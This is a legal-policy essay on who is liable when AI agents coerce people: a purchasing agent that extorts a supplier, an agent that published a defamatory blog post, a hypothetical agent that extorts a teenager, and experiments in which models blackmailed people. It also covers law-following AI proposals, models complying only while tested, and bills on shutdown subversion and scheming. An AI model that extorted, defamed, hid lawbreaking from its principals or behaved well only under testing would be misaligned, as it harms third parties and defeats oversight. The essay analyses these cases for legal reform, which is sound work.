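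Liability for coercion by AI agents matters because the Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. But Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, pointed out that an agent might do something criminal by human standards, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) reports both remarks in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

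Under English blackmail law, a demand with menaces is unwarranted unless the person making it believes it is justified. An AI agent arguably has no beliefs, so any demand it makes with menaces would be unwarranted. But the offence also requires a view to gain or an intent to cause loss. The manager wanted a gain, though not through menaces, so a court would have to combine the manager's purpose with the agent's words to find a complete offence.

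A manager who learns of the threat later and keeps the discount is more blameworthy, but may be no easier to prosecute. Section 875(d) punishes sending the threat, and approving it later doesn't create intent that nobody had at the time. Section 880 of the federal criminal code makes it a separate offence to knowingly keep the proceeds of extortion, but only if somebody committed extortion. A prosecutor would have a stronger case under the Hobbs Act if the manager found out before the supplier agreed, said nothing and then took the discount, because the manager would be obtaining property while knowing that the supplier gave it up out of fear.

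One way around the problem is to treat the agent as an employee. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a corporation can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. An agent haggling over prices for the retailer would meet both conditions. Just Security expects this kind of liability for AI agents to become increasingly likely. But the railroad was guilty because its employee had committed a crime, with the intent that the crime required. If the agent has no intent that the law recognises, it has committed no crime for which the retailer could be held liable in this way.

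Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a way to fill that gap in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intent could protect anyone who uses a program in place of a person. They want courts to apply objective standards instead, based on what someone did and what a reasonable person would have expected to follow. A court could presume that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or it could disregard intent and require the people behind the agent to take reasonable care. Those people would be liable in both cases.

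The presumption works well in the supplier's case. Anyone reading the message would see it as an attempt to get a discount through fear, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether a language model can want anything. The presumption is much less suitable for criminal trials. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for posting threats on Facebook because the jury had considered only how a reasonable person would understand his posts, not his own state of mind. He was charged under section 875(c), which is next to the extortion provision. Ayres and Balkin's approach would send the manager to prison for an intent that a court had attributed to software. The presumption is easier to defend in a civil case, where the retailer pays.

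### Suing for the money

The supplier has lost 15% of its income from future orders. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. Much of the supplier's difficulty is that civil claims for this kind of loss usually require intent.

Some US states let victims of extortion sue to recover what they paid. Under English law, people who lose money by giving in to a threat of unlawful action can sue for the tort (civil wrong) of intimidation. If a human buyer had made the threat, the retailer would probably have to pay under respondeat superior, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This rule can apply even if the employer had forbidden the conduct.

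When an AI agent makes the threat, the supplier faces the same obstacle as the prosecutor, because no employee has committed an intentional wrong. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and says they can't be legal agents. But judges have more freedom to develop civil law than criminal law, and they could simply ask whether the message would have been wrongful if an employee had sent it. Ayres and Balkin would support that, since they think a firm should not be able to reduce its duties by replacing people with software.

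The best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is less helpful to the supplier than it looks. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The customer recovered money without proving that anybody had meant to mislead him. But his claim was for negligent misrepresentation, one of the few kinds of negligence that cover pure economic loss, and it succeeded because he was entitled to rely on what the airline told him. The supplier did not rely on information in this way, and the threat it believed may have been accurate, in which case there was no misrepresentation.

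An ordinary negligence claim does not require intent. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A breach may not be very hard to prove. If the manager knew about earlier threats, failing to stop them is good evidence of carelessness. Even if the manager didn't know, the supplier could argue that the retailer should have tested the agent or had a person approve unusual messages.

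In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Drexel University law professor Anat Lior points out that courts can sometimes infer fault without looking inside an AI system, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. An agent's threat to publish a private email might support a similar inference, but a threat to report a real labelling breach would be weaker evidence of fault, since a careful firm's agent might mention the breach for good reasons.

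Duty and damage are the larger problems. An English case, *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), shows how sharply courts can distinguish between kinds of loss. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal in a furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It did not recover the £1,767 in profit on four more melts it could have completed if the power had stayed on, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

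California's courts apply a similar rule. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents left the area and local businesses lost customers. The state's supreme court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses could not recover purely economic losses in negligence. The judges feared that there would be no sensible limit to liability, since almost every business near a disaster loses some trade.

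That concern hardly applies to the supplier, because the agent addressed its threat to one identifiable firm. California allows an exception where the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant recovered profits it had lost because of a contractor's delays, although it had no contract with him. The supplier could try to rely on this case. The retailer would reply that the contractor was working on the restaurant's premises, whereas buyers and sellers bargain against each other and do not usually have to protect one another's profits. A court could decide either way, and that uncertainty would make it expensive for a small supplier to sue.

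### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has removed one possible defence. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, added the provision reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under it, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the retailer nor the model's developer could therefore argue that the agent alone was responsible for the threat.

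The section does not create a new claim, and Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as narrow. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The retailer could argue that it had no reason to expect a threat because the agent had completed thousands of negotiations without making one. In practice, this argument is close to the forbidden defence that the agent acted by itself, and courts will have to decide where to draw the line between them.

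The retailer could also blame the developer for a badly trained model, and the developer could blame the retailer's instructions. Each might reduce its share of the damages this way. Axios notes that responsibility may be divided further, among the cloud company that hosts a model, the business that customises the agent and the user who gives it a task.

AB 316 also leaves the supplier's two main problems in place. The retailer can still deny that it intended to extort anyone, because that denial disputes whether the supplier has proved its case rather than blaming the AI. The rule on pure economic loss also applies equally whether a person or a program caused the loss. AB 316 is most useful to people with physical injuries or property damage, who already have a claim and might otherwise have faced a new defense that blamed the AI.

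### Product liability and the new European directive

The supplier could instead sue the developer for selling a defective product. Product liability can apply even if the manufacturer was careful, so the supplier may not have to prove what anyone knew or intended. But US courts disagree on whether software is a product, and American product liability also generally excludes pure economic loss. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

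The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or causal link if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulties in proving it and shows that it is likely.

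The kinds of damage that the Directive covers would exclude most coerced payments:

| Damage | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except for the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless someone uses the data for professional purposes |
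| Pure economic loss, such as a coerced discount | No |

The Directive's preamble expressly excludes liability for pure economic loss or privacy violations alone. Only a natural person can claim for damage, so a supplier that trades as a company would have no claim even if the threat had led to the destruction of its files. Its owner might have one if the threat caused a diagnosed anxiety disorder. Compensation could then include earnings lost because of the illness, but not the discount itself. The owner would also have to persuade a court that a tendency to make threats is a safety defect, which is a new question.

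Claims outside the Directive depend on national law. French law has no general bar on compensating purely financial loss caused by negligence, while Germany's main negligence provision does not cover such loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault and causation easier to prove in claims outside the Directive, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

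### Bills that would make developers liable

Members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to make AI companies answer for what agents do. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill responds directly to the intrusions but would not help someone who received a threat.

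Two broader proposals could make developers liable. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, is mostly about safety standards and government testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it in November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

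The word "unintended" is important for the supplier because existing law works best when somebody ordered the threat, and this clause is aimed at cases where nobody did. The supplier is also a third party in the ordinary sense, because it never agreed to deal with the developer's model. But the clause would do little for the supplier unless the damages included purely financial loss.

A court applying such a clause would also have to decide whose intention matters. If the retailer's manager ordered the threat, the developer would argue that it was intended and that the manager should pay. But if the manager had only written "be ruthless", the manager might not have intended a threat, and yet the instruction might have contributed more to it than the model did. None of these bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed.

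### Cancelling the agreement without proving intent

Contract law gives the supplier a much better chance, because duress depends mainly on what happened to the person who gave in. The basic test in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* doesn't require the supplier to show that a human at the retailer planned the threat.

The retailer might answer that the threat came from the agent, not the retailer. This would be a risky argument, because the agent also made the deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. To enforce that contract, the retailer has to accept the agent's messages as its own, including the threat. Agency law generally does not let a principal keep the discount while disowning the message that produced it.

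Even if a court treated the agent as an outsider, the supplier could invoke Section 175 of the *Restatement*, which also covers threats by someone who is not a party to the contract. The victim can cancel unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave something of value or materially relied on the deal. A retailer whose own server contains a copy of the threat would have trouble proving that it had no reason to know.

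Some kinds of duress do depend on a state of mind. Threatening to sue is improper under the *Restatement* if the threat is in bad faith, and withholding a payment looks different if the retailer honestly believes it owes nothing. In England, Lord Burrows's test in the Times Travel case depended on whether a party genuinely believed in its claim or defence. A court applying rules like these to an agent's message would have to decide whose belief to examine.

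Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the contracts were void because the trader knew they rested on a mistake. To decide this, the court looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. That was reasonable for a program that always produced the same output from the same input, but it works less well for a language model, because no programmer chose the words of the threat. It would be better to look at the knowledge of whoever at the retailer knew whether the supplier's invoice was due.

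For the email threat, the supplier can mostly avoid these questions. Publishing a private email may be a civil wrong, which would make the threat improper. If publishing it isn't a civil wrong, the supplier can rely on the *Restatement*'s test for unfair exchanges instead. A court can apply either rule by looking at the message and the price.

Cancelling the agreement restores the supplier's old price and lets it reclaim the discount on orders already filled. Cancellation does not compensate the supplier for staff it had to dismiss in the meantime, and it gives nothing to a supplier that refused the demand and had its email published. A supplier that waits too long can also lose the right to cancel. In *The Atlantic Baron* (1979), an English judge found that a shipbuilder had used economic duress to extract an extra 10% from a buyer. The buyer still lost because it had waited about eight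 months after taking delivery before asking for the money back.

A shopper who received a similar threat from a retailer's agent could also benefit from the EU and UK rules on aggressive practices, which do not require intent either.

### The Rathbun operator

Scott Shambaugh has no contract to cancel and no payment to recover. His best claim is still defamation, which compensates for damage to reputation and so avoids the rule on pure economic loss. MJ Rathbun's operator was also its only apparent principal, and the extent of that person's liability depends on facts that only the operator and a few companies may know.

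If the operator ordered the attack, which Shambaugh thinks is possible but unlikely, the agent was a tool and the operator effectively wrote the post. The operator says that nobody ordered the attack or read the post before the agent published it. An American court could still find the operator negligent, assuming Shambaugh counts as a private individual. The operator gave the agent a blog, told it not to stand down and to respond without asking, and did not review what it wrote. A careful person might have expected such an agent to eventually publish something false about somebody.

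The operator could argue that the attack was hard to foresee because, in February 2026, hardly anyone had heard of an agent doing this to a stranger. That is a fair point, but it will be less convincing from anyone who sets up a similar agent now.

If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, the operator's inattention would help the operator, because someone who never read the post had no doubts about its truth. But once the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator knew about the post and left it online. American courts have sometimes held people liable for failing to remove defamatory material that they knew about and controlled, mostly in cases about physical property, such as a wall with graffiti. Shambaugh could argue that a blog run from the operator's machine is similar.

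A claim against the developer would be weaker. Rathbun ran on models from several companies, so Shambaugh would first have to find out which one wrote the post, then show that the model, and not the instruction file, was to blame.

All of this requires identifying the defendant. American courts allow people to sue an unknown "John Doe" and then demand records from companies that may be able to identify him. Because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts first require the claimant to produce evidence for the claim, as a New Jersey court did in *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001). English courts can order a third party involved in wrongdoing, even innocently, to reveal who was responsible.

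GitHub may have login records, and the model providers may have payment details, that could identify the operator. If the providers also kept the agent's conversations, those could show whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh has limited time to start a search, because England and many US states allow only a year to sue for defamation. In those places, the period would normally end in February 2027.

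## What it means for a law to require a disposition

If nobody at the retailer meant to threaten the supplier, conduct law can do little beyond cancelling the price cut. Legislators could try to prevent such threats by regulating the model inside the purchasing agent. For example, they could bar developers from releasing any model that makes extortionate threats in more than 1 of every 10,000 test negotiations.

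That rule would be a disposition mandate. Its drafters have to specify the behaviour, the situations in which it counts, the highest acceptable rate, who must meet that limit, and by when. The choice of situations matters as much as the limit, because a model that never threatens anyone under neutral instructions may make threats when its operator tells it to be ruthless. The developer may release the model only if *p* ≤ *L*, where *p* is the share of the specified situations in which the model makes an extortionate threat and *L* is the legal limit.

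A developer that releases a model with a rate of 90 in 1,000 breaks the law even if the model never threatens a supplier. If the model's rate is within the limit but it later threatens a supplier, the developer has still complied, and the supplier has only the remedies available under contract and tort law.

### Rules that resemble a disposition mandate

Several other kinds of rule also aim to make agents less coercive, but a company could obey any of them with a model that is still prone to threats:

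| Rule | What it requires | How to comply with a threat-prone model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on outputs | The agent sends no extortionate messages | Add a filter that blocks them |
| Duty to write instructions | The agent's instructions forbid threats | Add the sentence, whether or not the model obeys it |
| Duty of care in development | The developer takes reasonable precautions | Take sensible precautions that turn out not to work |
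| Duty to disclose | The developer publishes its test results | Publish bad results |
| Disposition mandate | The model's rate of threats stays within a limit | Impossible, if the test is sound |

A filter may protect the supplier as well as a better model would, as long as nobody removes it. Instructions are less dependable. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) discusses experiments by Anthropic in which models blackmailed people in simulated companies. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

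Disclosure has a different weakness. A retailer that sees a bad test result can pick another model, but it may not mind a model that gets discounts by frightening people. The supplier would mind but has no say in which model the retailer uses.

### Narrow and general mandates

A mandate can be narrow, requiring a specific disposition such as not making extortionate threats, or general, requiring the model to follow the law or a large part of it.

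The main attraction of a narrow mandate is that testers can write scenarios for a single behaviour fairly easily, but it doesn't cover any other behaviour. The MJ Rathbun agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh probably wasn't extortion under any of the laws discussed earlier, so a model inclined to do the same thing could pass a test for extortion. A general mandate could cover the attack as defamation, but complying would be much harder for the model, because it would have to work out what the law requires each time. For message (c), the offer to keep quiet about a labelling breach, the answer depends on the country, on whether the breach is a crime, and sometimes on what the buyer believes.

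A general mandate also cannot be stricter than the law it refers to. An agent that followed English law could have pressured Times Travel just as the airline did, by cutting the agency's tickets. Legislators who want agents to bargain more gently than the law requires of people would need a narrow mandate that states the extra restraint.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed proposal for a general mandate. Under it, the law would require AI agents, at least in high-stakes roles, to refuse to break the law for their principals. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and weigh the legal consequences of an action against its benefits. A henchman may still obey most laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched.

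One of the two main examples is an extortion case set in 2028. A group of cybercriminals tells an agent to find members of an online cryptocurrency chat who have just made large gains, and to extort them. The agent picks Kendall, a 16-year-old whose $1,000 investment is now worth more than $100,000. It uses data from brokers to link his email address to his real name, fabricates compromising images of him, and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows unless he hands over 90% of his coins within 24 hours. Kendall pays $90,000, and the agent forwards the money through a service that hides its origin.

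The criminals are guilty because they ordered the extortion, but the police would have to find them first. A law-following agent would have refused the order. The criminals would then look for a different agent, though, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect strong demand for agents that will break the law, including from ordinary people who don't mind minor violations.

The retailer's manager, who asked only for the lowest price, might be one of those people. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a henchman could hide its lawbreaking even from its principal, so that the principal can plausibly deny knowing about it. Conduct law has the most trouble with this kind of case, and a law-following agent would make a difference here. It would also look for the lowest price, but it wouldn't use the private email. It might threaten to buy elsewhere instead.

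The law currently places no duties on AI agents themselves. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that telling an AI to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to. They and their co-authors propose making agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe the simpler option of designing agents to obey the rules that would apply to a human in the same position, whether or not those rules legally bind the agent. Developers could do this today without any new law.

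Making AI agents legal actors has a similar precedent. Hernandez Delgado points to Spanish investment funds, which are not legal persons but have their own assets, can be sued or fined in their own name, and need a regulator's approval before they operate. If the law treated the purchasing agent like such a fund, the supplier could claim against money set aside for the agent without first proving what anyone at the retailer intended.

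### Duties from development to use

O'Keefe and colleagues identify four stages at which the law could impose duties on people and companies, and give a sample duty for each. The last column applies these duties to the purchasing agent.

| Stage | Sample duty | Effect in the supplier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an agent | Take reasonable care to make it law-following | The developer is liable if it skipped obvious tests |
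| Possessing one | Do not knowingly possess an agent that isn't law-following, with some exceptions | The retailer may have to give up the agent once it learns what the agent is like |
| Deploying one (making it available to others) | Strict liability if the agent isn't law-following | The company that supplied the agent is liable even if it was careful |
| Using one | Liability for knowingly using an agent that isn't law-following | The manager is liable if earlier threats had shown what the agent was like |

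The rule on developing an agent is a duty of care under the earlier definition, since a careful developer complies even if the agent turns out to be disposed to coerce. The rule on possession is closer to a disposition mandate, because the retailer can break it even if the agent never threatens anyone.

Governments could enforce these duties before or after an agent breaks the law. Some of the measures O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for after a violation would help the supplier a good deal. One is to extend negligence liability to purely financial losses when an agent acts unlawfully, which would remove the biggest obstacle to the supplier's negligence claim. Another is to let people cancel disadvantageous contracts that a henchman induced them to sign. A claim of duress requires the supplier to prove that it had no reasonable alternative, but this measure might not. The supplier would still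 have to show that the agent was a henchman, and a single threatening message may not prove that.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't think penalties afterwards are enough where the stakes are high. Lawbreaking by agents may be hard to detect or to trace to its cause, some companies will have too little money to pay damages, and legal immunities protect governments and their officials from many lawsuits. In those settings they want agents to be tested before deployment and permitted only if they reach a minimum score.

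O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are most confident about agents that exercise government power. Their other main example is a president who orders military agents to assassinate an election rival, which human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse to do. They suggest that Congress could make funding for government agents conditional on proof that the agents follow the law.

They are much less sure about private agents such as the retailer's. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say they have no strong view on how to regulate these, and that law enforcement and civil suits can probably handle much of the problem. The longer article gives reasons to require approval of private agents but also raises concerns about innovation and personal liberty. It suggests lighter rules, such as making developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. The leading proposal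 for law-following AI therefore does not recommend a mandate for the purchasing agent.

It also leaves open which laws an agent must follow and how to deal with unclear ones. The agent could predict what a court would decide, but O'Keefe and colleagues add that it must not count on bribing a judge or hiding evidence. By the same reasoning, it should not count on a supplier being unable to afford a lawsuit. If an agent threatened to withhold payment from such a supplier, it might correctly predict that no court would ever rule against it, but the threat would still be wrongful.

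### Why the law and not the developer's values?

Developers already train models to refuse some requests. O'Keefe and colleagues note that documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on how their models should behave mention obeying the law, alongside other principles that the companies chose. A lawmaker who wants to restrain agents could simply leave the choice of principles to developers. The argument for using the law instead runs roughly as follows:

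1. An agent that only serves its principal will harm other people when the principal wants it to or doesn't care.
2. Agents therefore need some constraint that their principals cannot simply switch off.
3. Developers currently choose most of these constraints, although the public didn't elect them and has little say in what they choose.
4. In a democracy, elected legislators make the law, independent courts interpret it, and voters can get it changed.
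5. When people disagree about values, the constraints on everyone's agents should come from the most legitimate source available.
6. Agents should therefore follow the law first, ahead of values that developers have picked.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the complaint about developers with Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google had been trying to make its images more varied. People then argued publicly about whose values a company should build into such a widely used product.

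Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, makes a similar case with the example of an assistant that books hotel rooms. An assistant that followed the law would not blackmail the hotelier for a cheaper rate, even if its user wouldn't mind. Boeglin thinks a user might accept a refusal more readily if the assistant cited the law than if it gave a purely ethical reason. That seems likely for blackmail, where most people would agree with the law.

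Switching to law does not remove the developer's discretion, however. Somebody has to decide which laws count, how much legal risk an agent may take, and how it should read an unclear statute. If developers make those decisions, they keep much of the power that prompted the objection. A regulator with an official test would take over more of it, but most regulators, like developers, are unelected.

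Hernandez Delgado questions whether the law is a good standard for agents, because laws can lag behind society, reflect the prejudices of dominant groups, and conflict from one country to the next. Boeglin replies that bad laws should be reformed for everyone, and that any other set of rules would have a weaker claim to legitimacy. This is a good answer for extortion in a democracy, since hardly anyone campaigns to legalise it. It is much weaker in countries without free elections, and Boeglin admits to being troubled by the thought of agents absorbing laws that discriminate by race, religion or sex.

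There is also a gap between a law's wording and its purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that a model trained to follow the letter of the law may find the closest thing to the banned conduct that the wording allows. A purchasing agent might learn to avoid the phrase "unless you cut your prices" and instead write that it would be a shame if the owner's email got out. A model that followed the law's spirit would not do this, but it would have to make the kind of moral and social judgements that the law was supposed to replace.

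I think this objection, though sound, proves less than it seems to.

Courts already treat veiled threats as threats, and a model could learn from thousands of decided cases what such wording is used for. Judging whether a polite sentence is blackmail takes some social understanding, but far less than deciding what price is fair.

A further problem is that legislators wrote these laws for people and expected imperfect obedience. Boeglin accepts that no agent could comply with every rule, and suggests that agents concentrate on laws that officials regularly enforce with meaningful sanctions. That would be a poor guide for coercion between businesses, because prosecutors rarely take up pricing disputes and small suppliers rarely sue large customers. An agent trained this way might learn that withholding a supplier's money is fairly safe.

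The law also permits much unpleasant behaviour. Where it gives no answer, one of Boeglin's options is for the agent to defer to its principal, which is the retailer in the supplier's case. Developers' own values might have restrained the agent. Kolt and colleagues avoid this problem by calling compliance with the law a "lower bound", to which developers can add other principles.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that law is a good standard for agents to follow, and developers could adopt that standard voluntarily. The case for compulsion also depends on the claim that some developers won't, which the likely demand for AI henchmen supports. The argument also doesn't favour a general mandate over a narrow one, because a statute against models that make extortionate threats would have the same democratic backing as the rest of the law if an elected legislature passed it.

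Legitimacy also doesn't make training easier. Hernandez Delgado finds no technical reason in the proposal to expect that developers can instil respect for law more reliably than other values, and warns of "performative compliance", where a model behaves lawfully only while being tested.

### Rules that already govern how models behave

Governments have begun to regulate model behaviour, though mostly for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The last row describes a bill, and the others describe rules in force.

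| Rule | What it looks at | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures and 2025 standard | Share of the model's answers that avoid 31 listed risks | The provider or an outside tester, and officials who handle registration | Correction orders, suspension of the service |
| US procurement order, July 2025 | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | The federal agency buying the model | Loss of the contract, with the vendor paying to remove the model |
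| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | National authorities | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Dangerous capabilities | A new federal agency | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |

China's law comes closest to requiring a disposition. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for what their public services generate. A provider that discovers illegal content must remove it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the technical requirements as a supporting document that adds detail to the Measures.

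The current national standard took effect in November 2025. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), providers must treat safety as one of the main measures of quality during training, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The standard defines these answers as the model's original output, before any other processing, so the model itself must reach 90% without the help of a filter.

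The standard also limits refusals. A model must decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal content, and answer all others. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that summarises the rules, gives the test figures. The provider keeps one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. When 300 questions are sampled from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second.

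A mandate on bargaining could copy this two-sided design. One set of test negotiations would give the model an incentive to blackmail a supplier, and another would check that it can still threaten to buy elsewhere. But a 90% pass mark would be far too low, because a model that made coercive threats in 90 of 1,000 test negotiations would pass. The rate in ordinary use may be much lower, since the tests are deliberately provocative.

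The standard's practical force is uncertain. It is formally a recommended standard, and it matters mainly because officials use it in registration and testing. CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard covers services offered to the public, so a retailer's in-house purchasing agent would probably fall outside it.

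The American order covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully and not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas. Agencies rely heavily on documents from the vendor, so in practice the order partly requires vendors to disclose information. Its method resembles the funding condition O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose, and Congress or a president could use the same method to require that the government's AI purchasing agents not threaten suppliers.

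Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the ban by putting such a system on the market, before anyone is harmed. But the article sets no test or acceptable rate, and it is unclear whether it covers an open threat like the purchasing agent's, which works because the supplier understands what the agent is doing.

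The EU has also considered a broader disposition, "lawlessness". The second draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, listed it among the tendencies that developers of the riskiest models should consider. This is a much lighter duty than keeping the tendency below a limit.

Kolt and colleagues point out that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. California's Act, however, is concerned with catastrophes, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Coercing someone into a 15% discount falls far below that threshold. The Act mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

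The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced in September 2026, focuses on what a system can do. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The bill would also ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit programs capable of subverting shutdown commands, which would include programs that had never done so.

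That approach would not work for threats. Any model that can write a crime novel or explain the law of blackmail can also write a blackmail note, so removing the capability would ruin the model for ordinary use. A law against coercive models has to address what they tend to do. One earlier federal bill begins to do this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill lists "scheming behavior" among the risks it covers, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

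None of these rules requires a model to bargain in a particular way, and a law that did so would apparently be the first. China's system has most of what such a law would need, including question banks, pass marks and limits on refusals, but its testers judge the content of an answer. The content would often be enough to identify message (d), with its private email, but not message (b), because a tester who reads "we will withhold your payment" cannot tell whether the retailer owes the supplier any money.

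## Whether a statute can separate threats from hard bargaining

Legislators must define a threat before they can limit how often a model makes one. They have to decide in advance which messages like the purchasing agent's four are threats and which are hard bargaining, and word the statute so that developers can train models to follow it and testers can apply it.

### Worse off than what?

A threat and an offer can describe the same choice. "Cut your price or we will stop ordering" and "We will keep ordering if you cut your price" give a supplier the same two options. To tell threats from offers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. A robber's victim would normally keep both her valuables and her health, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who doesn't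 pay for a holiday normally gets no holiday, so the travel agent is making an offer.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay "Coercion" started the modern debate, described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave can only gain, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him.

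Message (b) can produce the same conflict. Suppose the retailer always pays small suppliers 90 days late, although its contracts promise payment within 30 days. Its agent now writes that the retailer will pay this supplier on time in return for a 15% discount. The agent is offering a favour if the baseline is the retailer's usual practice, but threatening to withhold money the retailer owes if the baseline is the contract. A statute that used past practice as its baseline would reward the retailer for having always paid late.

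The moral baseline doesn't always give the natural answer either. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, an article on legal theory, discusses Nozick's example of a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20. One day the dealer demands an unpleasant task as well. If the dealer morally should not supply drugs at all, the addict has lost nothing he ought to have. Nozick still thought the demand was a threat. He proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the moral and normal baselines disagree.

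That solution causes trouble with message (a). A supplier with good reason to expect another year of orders has no right to them, but would prefer to keep them. Under Nozick's solution, "we will buy elsewhere" therefore becomes a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, summarises a similar objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off, yet he is only making them a poorer offer.

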